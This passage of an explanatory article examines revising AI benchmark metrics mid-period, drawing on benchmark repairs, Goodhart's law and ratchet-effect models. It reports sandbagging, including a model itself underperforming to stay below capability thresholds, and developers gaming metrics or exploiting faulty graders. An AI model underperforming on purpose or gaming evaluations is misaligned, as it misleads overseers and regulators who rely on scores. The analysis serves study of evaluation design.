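# Changing an AI evaluation metric during a fixed evaluation period

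## What changes when a metric is revised midway

An AI evaluation metric is a procedure for judging an AI system's behaviour. Its result may be a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), a rank on a leaderboard, a reward during training, or a pass on a safety test. Evaluators usually keep the metric fixed for a while so that results can be compared and developers know what they are working towards. The evaluation period is the time for which the evaluator has promised a fixed metric or led others to expect one. People often find faults in the metric before this period ends. The evaluator must then either keep using a flawed metric or make a mid-period revision, which is any change to the metric that the evaluator announces or puts into effect before the period ends.

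That choice can affect more than rankings. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, points to the European Union's AI Act. Under the Act, benchmarks will help determine whether a high-risk system is accurate and robust enough, and whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

### The parts of a metric

In this section, "metric" has a wider meaning than the scoring formula alone, which is how researchers often use the word. The wider meaning is more useful for studying revisions because a change to almost any part of an evaluation can alter the outcome. A metric here has five parts: the tasks; the grader, meaning the code, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded; the rule that combines the results; the baseline, a measured starting value from which the evaluator calculates a later target or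 limit; and the pass mark.

A revision can change the tasks, as happened with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an AI agent must carry out through a computer's command line. Within months of its release, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues found faults in 28 of the tasks (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026), and the repaired set became version 2.1. The revision also changed the baseline for time and memory limits. Contributors had set each task's limits based on their own resource use, and some were so tight that even the reference solution, the known-correct answer supplied with the task, ran into them. The auditors measured what that solution and its test needed, and raised the tight limits to at least 1.5 times that amount.

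A revision can change the grader, as happened with τ²-bench, which tests agents on simulated customer service. Its release 1.0.1 repaired the grading code for banking conversations. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced the resulting score changes to that code, and one model rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth without any new runs. An earlier release, 1.0.0, changed the rule for combining results into a score. In version 0.2.0, according to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), a retail task counted as a success only if the final database was right and the agent had also given the required information. For 112 retail tasks, version 1.0.0 instead combined the database check with a language model's judgments of written statements, although only 40 of those tasks had any statements to judge. Weights are also part of the combining rule. *What Does an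 LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) reports that giving each τ²-bench service domain equal weight moved scores by at most 2.2 points, less than similar reweighting did on two other benchmarks.

When another part of an evaluation changes, the pass mark may have to change too. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) replaced its grading model with one from another model family. The agents' ranking stayed the same, but their scores rose by about 11.5 points. If the shift is the same for all systems, a pass mark of 80 under the old grader is equivalent to about 91.5 under the new one.

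### Corrections, changes of aim, and reaching back

A correction makes a metric follow its published rules without changing what counts as success. For example, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran a general-purpose agent program on an airline customer-service test, and the program often ended its conversations in a way that never triggered the grader. Only 51% of its attempts received a grade, and the leaderboard stored the rest as failures. When Liu applied the test's own rule to the ungraded attempts, the program went from 13 points behind a rival to a tie.

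Changing what a metric rewards requires different behavior from the agents being tested. If the airline test began to reward short conversations, an agent tuned to resolve every complaint at length would score worse, even though its behavior was acceptable under the old metric.

Many revisions fall between the two. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to speed up a database query, and the test failed any solution that changed the database file at all, a restriction the instructions didn't mention. The maintainers added the restriction to the instructions rather than removing it from the test. This created a new requirement for developers who had read only the instructions, but not for those who had studied the test, so whether it is a correction depends on which text counts as the published rule.

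In *The Rule of Law and its Limits*, Marmor (2003) restates the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's conditions that rules must meet if people are to follow them. Two of these conditions bear on the distinction between correcting a metric and giving it a new aim. Officials should apply the rules as published, and rules should not apply to conduct that came before them. A correction helps the evaluator apply the published rule faithfully, even when it affects old results. Applying a new aim to old results violates the second condition, because no developer could have acted on that aim.

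So it matters whether a revision applies only to new behaviour or also to past behaviour. Release 2.0.0 of τ²-bench applies only to new results, and its maintainers keep the older ones on a separate leaderboard tab with a warning that the two sets are not comparable. Re-scoring means applying a new version of the metric to results already recorded under the old one. Release 1.0.0 changed the success criteria of 14 of the 50 airline tasks, and its list of changes carried no warning about comparability. When Liu ran the benchmark's own re-grading command on 800 older conversations, 77 verdicts flipped, some in each direction. Notice is the time between the announcement of a revision and the first behaviour scored under it, so a developer gets no notice when the evaluator re-scores old results.

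### Gaming and Goodhart's law

Gaming means raising the score, or making a future target easier, without the improvement the evaluator wants the metric to track. It usually stops short of fraud. In *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Hood and Piotrowska compare it to tax avoidance rather than tax evasion. They also retell a Soviet cartoon about a factory that met a nail target set in tons by making one enormous nail, which was real output and broke no rule.

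The underlying problem is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in the 1970s. Central banks had begun to set policy by monetary measures that moved steadily with inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. Goodhart concluded that an observed regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes" (quoted in Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's Measured Is What Matters*). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

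In machine learning the measure is a target from the start. Training a neural network consists of adjusting its parameters to reduce a numerical cost, as Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, observe. They also summarise David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's division of Goodhart's law into four mechanisms:

- regressional: the score is an imperfect stand-in for the goal, so picking the top scorers also picks up luck and error;
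- extremal: the link between score and goal holds in the ordinary range and fails at the extremes;
- causal: score and goal move together without the score producing the goal, so pushing up the score may do nothing;
- adversarial: someone sets out to exploit the score.

A revision that blocks a known exploit deals with the adversarial mechanism and may leave the others where they were.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) helps explain how much harm an unrevised metric can do. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, where raising the score further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that how the correlation between score and goal changes as the score is optimised depends on the tail of the discrepancy between them, which is roughly how often very large discrepancies occur. Intuitively,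 if large discrepancies are not very rare, the highest scores come mostly from the discrepancy and are weak evidence about the goal.

That proof assumed that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption and found that the nature of the effect stays the same when extreme values of both are rare. They also give an example with a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which over-optimisation occurs. Midway through a period, delaying a revision to the metric wastes effort under the weak form, while under the strong form every further month of optimisation makes things worse. The evaluator will seldom know which form applies, since the metric is used because the goal is hard to observe.

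### When gaming happens, and who does it

People who expect an evaluator to compute the next target from this period's results can benefit from holding back, because a strong result now leads to a harder target later. This holding back is called the ratchet effect. Bevan and Hood quote a saying about Soviet industry: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". An AI developer could do the same by submitting a weaker model or by making a model underperform on the test. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and Eriksson and colleagues list it among the newer concerns about benchmarks.

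Gaming the current metric is a familiar problem. English family doctors once had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair, who apparently didn't know, that many practices therefore refused to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. The closest equivalent in AI is when test material gets into training data and scores rise because the model has already seen it. Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco note in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that OpenAI disclosed such leaks for GPT-4. The leaks were inadvertent but still made the scores less reliable.

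When a new metric is introduced, people start looking for loopholes again. Hood and Piotrowska studied controls on British public spending, where officials placed items in whichever category got the better treatment. New categories meant to limit this gave them new boundaries to exploit. A remedy for gaming can also encourage it at another time. Bevan and Hood note that a single common target lets strong performers get worse until they approach it, but if the target-setter responds by basing each target on past performance, the ratchet effect grows.

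Evaluators can game a metric too. Bevan and Hood warn that target-setters have reasons to cheat, and describe the cynical view of a government that wants better reported figures and does not ask how hospitals got them. Revising a metric mid-period gives evaluators a cleaner way to do this. Once results are on file, re-scoring them takes little compute (Liu ran no agents and called no models), so the evaluator, or a developer lobbying it, can work out who would win under each candidate revision and then argue for the one that produces the winner they want. Each candidate might be defensible on its own.

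People may suspect that a revision favors certain models even when nobody acts in bad faith. Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, published a repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test on which it competes. Buchanan and colleagues included all 11 tasks flagged there in their own repairs, which suggests that the faults were real. Their audit also drew on leaderboard runs, so they could see which systems had failed which tasks. They wrote down repair conventions for each type of fault. When a repair changed a task's difficulty, they recorded the change and did not tune the task back to its old pass rate.

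### A worked example

Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a pass mark of 80%. System A passes 82 tasks and system B passes 78. Midway through the period ten tasks prove faulty, and the evaluator drops them.

| | All 100 tasks | The ten faulty tasks | The other 90 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 82 (82%, pass) | 8 | 74 (82.2%, pass) |
| System B | 78 (78%, fail) | 2 | 76 (84.4%, pass) |

The correction is sound, but it reverses the ranking and lets B pass. A's developer cannot fairly claim credit for eight tasks that measured nothing, but it can ask how the evaluator found these ten. If someone looked for faults only among the tasks that B had failed, the outcome would be biased towards B even if every fault they found was real.

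It can also ask why the evaluator dropped the tasks instead of repairing them, because repairing them could change the result. If A had actually solved *a* of the ten and B had solved *b*, the scores with the repaired tasks would be 74 + *a* and 76 + *b* out of 100. Both systems would miss the 80% pass mark if the old grader was too lenient and neither had solved any of the ten, but they would pass with 84 and 86 if it was too strict and both had solved all ten. A keeps its lead only if *a* exceeds *b* by more than two. The wording of the pass mark also matters after the deletion. Both systems pass if the rule requires 80% of the tasks, which is now 72 of 90, but both fail if it requires 80 tasks.

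B's developer has a different complaint. B failed because of broken tasks, and if the correction applies only from now on, that undeserved failure stays on its record. The developer may have lost customers over it and can reasonably ask for B to be re-scored soon.

The hardest case is a system C that had passed 81 tasks, including all ten faulty ones. Without those ten, it drops to 71 of 90, or 78.9%, and loses a pass that its developer may already have acted on. The developer has no good argument that C deserved the pass, but it can reasonably ask for some time to improve C before the evaluator withdraws the pass.

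The corrected gap between A and B is 2.2 percentage points, which is too small to establish which system is better. For a system with a true success rate near 80%, the standard error of a score on 90 tasks is about four percentage points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 90).

### The dispute and the evidence

People disagree about how often an evaluator should revise a metric. Some want routine revision because it spoils the tricks that developers have learned. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology argues that every metric decays under enough optimisation, and proposes a sunset clause, under which a benchmark lapses unless someone revalidates it. Bevan and Hood would keep detailed targets partly uncertain, open to inspection afterwards but not in real time. Others start with the needs of people who must act on the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016)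 cites Friedrich Hayek, who wanted government to keep to "rules fixed and announced before-hand" so that people could plan their affairs. Marmor notes the usual assumption that people cannot follow law that changes too often, though he doubts that more stability is always better. Fixing the procedure while leaving the content open would resolve part of the disagreement, as in Bevan and Hood's example of a lottery, whose players can know exactly how it works without knowing the numbers. This would still be little help to a developer who needs to know what to build.

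The evidence is uneven. Formal models show what a rational developer would do under certain assumptions, and they predict the direction of an effect better than its size. Controlled experiments can establish cause because the experimenter decides who faces a changing metric, though the stakes are usually small. Some studies score the same systems under old and new rules, as Liu did with saved conversations and as a study of Italian universities did. These studies isolate the metric's effect on scores and ranks, but because they hold behaviour constant, they cannot show how anyone would respond. The record of AI benchmarks shows what evaluators did, mostly with nothing to compare it against. Richer evidence of how people respond when money and jobs are at stake comes from outside AI, from job training programmes and car emission limits, where the analyst has to separate the effect of the rule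 change from everything else that changed at the time. Clinical trials, health-plan ratings and financial benchmarks have written rules for midway changes, which show what institutions have found workable but not whether something else would have worked better.

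## Models of how expected revisions weaken effort

Economists have studied the ratchet effect since the era of Soviet planning. The effect is the temptation to hold back so that later targets stay easy. Their models usually feature a factory or regulated firm, which corresponds to the AI developer, and a planner or regulator, which corresponds to the evaluator. The models differ mainly in what each side knows and in whether the evaluator can make a binding promise.

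### The ratchet effect in numbers

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled an enterprise whose target follows its past performance over many periods. In a simple version, with a developer in place of the enterprise, the developer earns this amount each period:

b(y − T)

Here y is its score, T is the target and b is the reward per point above the target. The next target is:

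T + λ(y − T)

The number λ is the share of the gap that the evaluator adds to the target. With λ = 0.5, a developer that beats a target of 60 by 10 points faces a target of 65 next time.

Suppose the developer scores one extra point now and leaves all its later scores unchanged. It earns b at once. The next target is higher by λ, so it loses bλ in the next period. After that the target drifts back towards the unchanged scores, and the increase shrinks to λ(1 − λ), then to λ(1 − λ)², and so on. If the developer discounts the future at a rate r per period, its losses add up to:

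b[λ/(1 + r) + λ(1 − λ)/(1 + r)² + …] = bλ/(r + λ)

Subtracting this from b leaves the true value of the extra point:

b·r/(r + λ)

With r = 5% and λ = 0.5, that is 0.05/0.55, or one eleventh of the face value. The figure is low because the increases in the target, before discounting, add up to exactly one point. The developer therefore gives back the full reward over the next few periods and gains only from having received it earlier. Slower adjustment preserves more of the incentive. The developer keeps a third of the face value with λ = 0.1 and one twenty-first with λ = 1.

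An evaluator could in principle restore the incentive by making b eleven times larger. A firm that sets its own bonuses can do this, but a leaderboard's operator doesn't control what customers and investors will pay for a higher rank.

How much expected revisions weaken effort also depends on the form of the reward. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues studied managers who got a fixed bonus for reaching the target and a further reward for exceeding it. They found that such managers produce below their potential only under certain conditions. Passing an AI evaluation resembles earning the fixed bonus. A developer that reaches the pass mark earns a pass, which may be worth having even if the next pass mark rises. Points above the mark earn little now and still raise the later mark, so scores would probably bunch just above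 the current one.

### A target that stays fixed for five periods

Now suppose the evaluator keeps the target fixed for five periods, then resets it based on the fifth period's score, using the same λ. An extra point in any of the first four periods does not affect later targets, so the developer keeps the full incentive during those periods.

In the fifth period, by contrast, an extra point earns 1 (taking b as 1) but raises the target by 0.5 in each of the next five periods. At a 5% discount rate, a payment of 1 in each of those periods is worth 4.33 today, so the higher target costs 0.5 × 4.33, or about 2.16, over those periods. Half of the remaining increase survives each later reset, which brings the total cost to about 3.56 and makes holding back more profitable than earning the extra point.

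A fixed period therefore protects effort for most of its length but moves the gaming into the window that the evaluator uses to set the next target. The developer might not need to do worse work, since it could finish a better model and release it just after the window closes. A car emission limit calculated from one year's measured emissions creates the same kind of window. Lengthening the fixed period strengthens the incentive to game the window, because each point scored there affects more periods. With ten periods instead of five, the loss in the next block alone rises from 2.16 to 3.86.

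The evaluator could instead base the new target on the average of all five scores. The table shows the net value of an extra point under each rule, including the effects of all later resets, again with b = 1, r = 5% and λ = 0.5.

| Period in which the developer scores the extra point | Reset every period | Reset on the fifth score | Reset on the five-period average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
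| 2 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.09 | −2.56 | 0.29 |

Averaging weakens effort throughout, but it never rewards a worse score more than a better one. It is probably the better choice for a metric where a single bad period could mislead buyers or regulators.

### Why able and weak developers end up looking alike

The evaluator in that model follows a mechanical rule, but in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) the evaluator chooses whatever second-period terms look best after the first result. The evaluator is a regulator that pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The project's cost depends on the firm's efficiency, which only the firm knows, and on its effort, which the regulator cannot see. A middling result could come from an efficient firm that made little effort or an inefficient one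 that worked hard. After the first period, the regulator updates its beliefs about the firm's efficiency and offers new terms, which the firm may refuse.

Suppose each type of firm produced a different first-period result, so that the regulator could infer its efficiency exactly. The regulator would then set second-period terms that left every firm with no surplus. A firm could do better by imitating a slightly less efficient one. Moving slightly away from its best first-period choice costs it almost nothing, but the regulator then underestimates its efficiency and leaves it a surplus in the second period.

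The regulator could try to stop firms from looking weaker than they are by rewarding good first-period results more generously. Less efficient firms would then imitate more efficient ones, collect the reward and quit before the demanding terms took effect. Let g be the rate at which a firm's first-period payoff changes as it moves towards the result of a slightly weaker firm, and let δ be the weight it puts on the second period. To keep firms from imitating weaker ones, g must be no more than −δ, and to keep them from imitating stronger ones, g must be at least zero. Because g can't meet both conditions, Laffont and Tirole conclude that no first-period scheme can separate all types of firm.

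Able and weak firms therefore post the same results, which economists call pooling. When the regulator is already fairly sure how efficient the firm is, the best scheme involves a lot of pooling. Firms can be partly separated into ordered bands, but only coarse ones. If the disutility of effort e is αe²/2, any two cost levels that firms choose in such an equilibrium must differ by at least δ/α. On a leaderboard, broad grades could therefore still be informative when small differences in score were not.

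Total effort does not necessarily fall. In one of Laffont and Tirole's cases, the regulator foresees the problem and sets a single cost target for every firm. Average first-period effort is then the same as it would be under a binding promise, but the ablest firms work less than is efficient and the weakest work more. The regulator also loses information about the firms' abilities.

Some versions of this behaviour do not require hidden ability. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes a farsighted agent that departs from an early plan to change a shortsighted principal's later plans. It distinguishes this from a ratchet effect because neither side has private information and both may gain. An evaluator could face similar behaviour if it updates pass marks by formula without considering how developers will respond.

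### When nobody knows how hard the test is

With a new benchmark, the developer may know no more than the evaluator about how hard the tasks are. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar, 2014) studies this case, in which both sides start with the same information and only effort is hidden. If the developer reduces its effort, it gets a worse result, and the evaluator, assuming full effort, concludes that the test is hard.

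These numbers illustrate an example from a 2013 draft by Bhaskar. Suppose a developer working at full effort succeeds 80% of the time if the benchmark is easy and 60% if it is hard, and low effort lowers both chances by 20 percentage points. The developer and the evaluator both start out thinking that easy and hard are equally likely. The evaluator expects full effort, so it puts the chance that the benchmark is easy at 57% after a success and 33% after a failure. A developer that secretly made a low effort puts those chances at 60% and 40%. After either result, the developer thinks the benchmark is more likely to be easy than the evaluator does, so it can expect later terms to be more generous than it needs.

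To deter slacking, the evaluator has to reward success more steeply in the first period. But Bhaskar shows that when effort can vary continuously, a reward steep enough to do this makes overwork profitable, because a developer that makes the test look easy can quit before the harder terms apply. In his basic model, the evaluator cannot induce any intermediate level of effort in the first period. This result depends on the developer's right to quit and on terms that leave it no surplus. Where a floor on payments guarantees the developer a surplus, the effect differs, and for some parameter values the prospect of later terms strengthens effort.

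### What commitment cures and what it costs

If the regulator in Laffont and Tirole's model could commit in advance, it would offer the same terms in both periods and ignore what it learned in the first, so the ratchet effect would disappear. But it would have to keep those terms even after learning that they were too generous to an able firm.

Laffont and Tirole thought such promises were often impossible. A government can't bind its successors, and people who write contracts can't foresee every contingency, so someone keeps the discretion to change the terms later. The contingencies they had in mind were new tasks and technologies that nobody can describe in advance, which fits AI evaluation rather well. Bhaskar mentions that Lincoln Electric managed without a formal commitment by building a reputation for never cutting its piece rate when it learned how much its workers could produce.

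Dealing with many parties can help an evaluator in the same way. In *Turning the Ratchet* (2024), a principal that exploits what one agent has revealed loses the trust of all the others, who then stop revealing anything. The principal's fear of this partly replaces a binding promise. The operator of a public leaderboard is in a similar position if developers watch how it treats other developers.

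These models of commitment assume that the measurement is sound. If the grader is faulty, promising to keep the metric fixed has a further drawback, because developers keep their full incentive to exploit the fault. Suppose effort is proportional to the incentive and half of it goes into exploiting the fault. Under a fixed but faulty metric, useful effort is 0.50 of what a sound fixed metric would produce. Under a repaired metric whose target ratchets every period, it is 0.09 with the values used earlier. The faulty fixed metric therefore does better if the exploit only wastes effort. If each unit of effort spent on the exploit also does 1.5 units of harm, the faulty fixed metric yields 0.50 − 0.75, or −0.25, and the repaired metric is better even with its ratchet.

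To stop the ratchet, the evaluator needs to promise only that it won't use a developer's results to make that developer's target harder. It can keep the right to repair the grader. Limited promises have some theoretical support. Laffont and Tirole cite work by David Baron and David Besanko in which a regulator commits only to treat the firm "fairly" in the second period, which is enough to make separation feasible.

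*Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* examines distorted measures and ratchet effects together. In its analysis, either more distortion or a stronger ratchet may increase the optimal reward, so a faulty metric does not necessarily call for smaller rewards.

### Replacing a metric that people have learned to game

In the models discussed so far, an expected revision weakens effort. It can also strengthen effort if people expect it to make their knowledge of the metric's weak points useless.

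Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Learning to Game the System*, modelled a worker whose firm wants him to do two tasks. Each performance measure responds more to one task than to the other, and at first nobody knows which. A worker who does only one task and escapes detection learns that the measure favours that task, and he can go on neglecting the other. The firm can replace the measure at a cost. The task the new measure favours is independent of the one the old measure favoured, so the worker's knowledge loses its value.

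The best policy depends on how much the firm and the worker value their future together. If they value it highly, the firm can promise enough to keep the worker honest under a single measure forever. If they value it very little, no policy works. In between, if the cost of replacement is low enough, the firm should replace the measure with a constant probability at the end of each period. The worker then does both tasks throughout, so the firm replaces measures even though they haven't been gamed.

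As a rough example, suppose a worker already knows the weak point, escapes detection 80% of the time and discounts the next period by 5%. If the firm never replaces the measure, he can expect the equivalent of about 4.2 periods of easy work (1/(1 − 0.8 × 0.95)). A 30% chance of replacement each period cuts that to about 2.1, so finding the weak point is worth much less.

Replacing measures early and then leaving them alone would best deter shirking in the first period, but the worker could wait until replacements became unlikely and start exploring then. The same reasoning applies in every later period, so the probability of replacement stays constant. Li and colleagues see a parallel in General Electric, which from the 1970s overhauled its evaluation system from time to time to emphasise new goals, not because employees were gaming the old one.

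When people discover a measure's weak points mostly by working under it, the best policy in Li and colleagues' model is instead to keep the measure for a set number of periods and then always replace it, accepting some gaming before the end. AI benchmarks often look more like this case, since test material can leak into training data without anyone probing for faults. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) likewise describes a benchmark's validity as declining while developers solve the easy items, then the hard ones, until the benchmark is no longer informative.

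The model's weakest assumption, at least for AI, is that a new measure makes old knowledge worthless. A developer that has learned to tune an AI system to one coding benchmark has probably learned something about tuning to the next. In the simulations in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), anti-gaming updates had only a small effect from one period to the next, and many firms moved to the edge of the new rule instead of complying with its purpose. If old knowledge stays useful, the metric would have to be replaced more often, or changed more each time, than in the model to have the same effect.

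An evaluator can also make a benchmark's replacement depend on scores. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), an index of how far AI could change industries and firms, drops a benchmark in the next annual cycle once the five leading models solve more than 90% of it on average. This rule restores a little of the ratchet effect. If the five scores are 91, 91, 90, 90 and 89, the average is 90.2, and one developer can keep the benchmark in use by scoring 1.5 points lower. Few developers would lower their scores to influence this index, but a developer might do so if it led on an important benchmark and feared doing worse on the replacement.

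### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

The ratchet effect depends on repeated dealings. Large developers do submit one model after another to the same evaluators, but benchmarks go out of use and companies leave the market. If there is a 30% chance each period that one of these happens, a developer with a discount rate of 5% behaves as if the rate were 50% (1.05/0.7 − 1). Under Weitzman's formula, it then keeps half of the incentive instead of one eleventh. The one-eleventh figure is probably too pessimistic for a field that changes this fast.

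The ratchet effect also requires ability to carry over from one period to the next. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021) studies a seller who learns from a buyer's past choices, and gives examples in which the effect need not appear because the buyer's values for different goods are negatively correlated. The AI equivalent would be a new metric on which developers that did well before tend to do badly. Such cases seem rare, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on the next.

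Private knowledge is a more natural assumption. *The Benchmark Ceiling* points out that the organisations that build the most capable systems know the most about what those systems can do. But once a model is public, an evaluator can run it independently. A developer can still hide an unreleased model, or how much better a released one would do with more careful set-up.

Competition is the strongest reason to doubt that developers will hold back. Companies put benchmark scores in press releases, and buyers use them to compare systems. Laffont and Tirole contrast their firm, which may want to look inefficient, with the employee in Bengt Holmström's model, who faces a competitive labour market and tries to look able. In the five-period example, the developer no longer gains by holding back in the last period if a point is worth more than about 2.6 times as much in the market as under the metric.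 Competition nearly eliminated the ratchet effect in a laboratory test reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010). Some of the earlier evidence for the effect may also be unreliable. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) uses a dynamic model to show that the tests in past studies can detect the effect where there is none.

Rivals also help when everyone faces the same target. If the evaluator updates a common target from the average score of ten developers, each developer's effect on it is a tenth as large. With r = 5% and λ = 0.5, the remaining incentive rises from one eleventh to ten elevenths. Human ratings already have a common standard of this sort. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that people judged unchanged language models more harshly over time, apparently because other models had improved,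 while the ranking stayed stable. However, a shared target is vulnerable to collusion. Bhaskar cites workplace studies in which workers agreed to limit output and punished those who broke the norm.

Competition protects much less against weakened effort when a high score brings restrictions. If crossing a capability threshold triggers extra scrutiny, developers have an incentive to make their models look less capable, even if the threshold never changes. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists the possibility that a model itself underperforms for this reason.

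### Which revisions set off the ratchet

An expected revision can weaken effort when developers think their own good results will make their later targets harder. The clearest case is when an evaluator sets a baseline from a developer's own score, then raises the pass mark because the developer beat it. A pass mark raised because of new evidence about harm may be just as hard to meet, but developers can't prevent that increase by holding back, so expecting it gives them no reason to do so.

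Correcting a grader doesn't normally cause a ratchet effect, because the correction depends on the published rule rather than the developer's score. Developers who expect corrections have less reason to look for exploits, which is what the evaluator wants. The ratchet effect can still arise if the evaluator checks only the highest scores for faults. A developer might then keep its score just below the level that triggers an audit, especially if audits can only lower scores.

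After a correction, evaluators may also change the pass mark. If they raise it from 80 to 91.5 to offset a more generous grader, as in the earlier example, the standard stays the same. Raising it to 95 because the repaired scores show that developers are stronger than anyone thought would be a ratchet, and developers who expected this would have had reason to hide their strength.

Raising the target after success need not discourage effort if the evaluator announces the steps in advance and rewards each one. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) models a series of increasingly difficult levels with promotion and relegation. The evaluator's best design usually produces steady improvement up to the top level, but not when gaming takes very little effort.

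*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a threshold based on how fast capabilities have been improving. A developer that hid part of one model's ability would lower that model's measured gain, but the next model's gain would look larger by the same amount. If real progress exceeded the threshold by two points with every release, the developer would have to hide two points in the first release, four in the second and six in the third to stay within the threshold.

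## Models of notice, secrecy and influence over the new metric

Developers who know exactly what an evaluator will test can prepare for that and neglect everything else. Telling them less may broaden their effort, but it also makes it harder for them to plan and for outsiders to check the evaluation. An evaluator can create this uncertainty without changing the rules by announcing beforehand that it will choose the tasks at random. A surprise revision, by contrast, changes the rules after developers have relied on them.

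### A random draw and a surprise compared

Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between two skills, coding and translation, and each skill's level is the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluator cares about the average of the two levels.

If the evaluator announces that it will test only coding, the developer puts all 10 units into coding. Coding skill reaches 3.16, translation stays at 0, and average skill is 1.58. If the evaluator instead announces that it will draw one of the skills after the work is finished, the best split is 5 and 5. Both skills then reach 2.24, so average skill is also 2.24.

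Suppose the evaluator announces coding and then tests translation. A developer that believed the announcement scores 0, and average skill is still 1.58 because the effort has already gone into coding. Any benefit comes later, if developers learn to distrust announcements. A developer that expects a 20% chance of another switch does best by moving about 0.6 units of effort to translation, which raises average skill to 1.92. If it puts the chance at 50%, it ignores the announcement and splits its effort evenly, as it would under the draw.

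Repeated surprises can therefore produce as much breadth as an honest draw, but only once developers no longer believe the evaluator. The evaluator could not then credibly ask every developer to spend six months on an urgent safety problem.

Testing both skills and publishing the average would also lead to an even split, so in this example the draw's only advantage is that it halves the testing. The draw leads to an even split only if effort has diminishing returns. If a skill's level were one-tenth of the square of the effort, a developer facing the draw would put all its effort into one skill, for an expected score of 5 compared with 2.5 from an even split.

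Choosing the metric at random works less well when prizes depend on rank. Suppose two developers compete and only the higher scorer earns anything. One has a skill level of 2.24 in both coding and translation, and the other has 3.16 in coding and 0 in translation. If the evaluator tests one skill drawn at random, each developer wins half the time, so balance brings no advantage. If the evaluator tested both skills and averaged the scores, the balanced developer would always win. For a leaderboard where only first place counts, testing every skill is probably better than drawing one at random, if the evaluator has the resources.

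An evaluator can also announce the conditions under which it will change the metric. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi et al., 2025) studies systems in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Its design combines public and private evaluation with rules that automatically switch the system's policy when early-warning indicators become critical. A benchmark could similarly replace its tasks once scores on public tasks exceeded scores on private ones by a set margin. Developers would know what triggers a change but not when it would happen.

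### Random tests when the evaluator doesn't know every skill

An evaluator can't test everything that matters if it doesn't know about all of it. Developers often have private tests that cover more. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), model this as a game between one evaluator and one developer, each of whom knows about only some tasks. The evaluator wants good performance on all tasks, including those it doesn't know about, weighted by their importance to society, while the developer wants a high published score.

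The evaluator first publishes its scoring rule and its procedure for choosing tasks. The developer sees both and chooses a model. The evaluator then runs the procedure and posts the score.

If the procedure always picks the same published tasks, the developer optimises for those. Truong and colleagues prove that a fixed test can't guarantee the best result for society when the evaluator knows only some of the tasks. Their proof adds one important task from outside the published set, on which a different model would do best. The theorem doesn't show that such cases are common, and a fixed test may do little harm if most skills improve together.

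Under the random alternative, the evaluator draws a single task from a private set, and the developer optimises for whatever it believes that set might contain. The evaluator benefits from seeming better informed than it is, because the developer may fix a dangerous failure that the evaluator has never thought of, suspecting that the set includes a test for it.

The loss to society under this rule is at most:

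4B × TV

B is the most that any one task's score can differ between models. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from the tasks' true importance, on a scale from 0 to 1. If B is 1, the loss can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below 0.25. A distance of 0.05 guarantees a loss of no more than 0.2. Nobody can observe the developer's beliefs directly, so an evaluator would struggle to know whether this guarantee applies.

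Drawing a sample of tasks adds noise to the score. When the evaluator draws k tasks from a large set, the variance of the score is about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of the system's results across tasks. For a system that passes 80% of pass-or-fail tasks, the earlier standard error of about four percentage points on 90 tasks grows to 40 points on a single task.

Drawing more tasks reduces the noise but reveals more of what the evaluator tests. In the repeated version of the game, if the evaluator reveals k of the N existing tasks per round, the loss after t rounds is at most 4B·kt/(kt + N). With N = 400 and B = 1, the bound after ten rounds is about 0.10 for k = 1 and 0.67 for k = 8.

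The evaluator can counter this leak by revising what it tests. In another version of the model, the evaluator keeps discovering neglected tasks, for example through incident reports or audits, and moves a share ρ of its testing towards them each round. What developers learn about the mix of tasks then goes out of date, and the loss eventually falls. Fresh questions of the same kind don't have this effect, because developers also learn which kinds of task the evaluator favours. The evaluator is in effect making a mid-period revision every round, under a procedure that everyone knows in advance.

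Truong and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb for the number of tasks:
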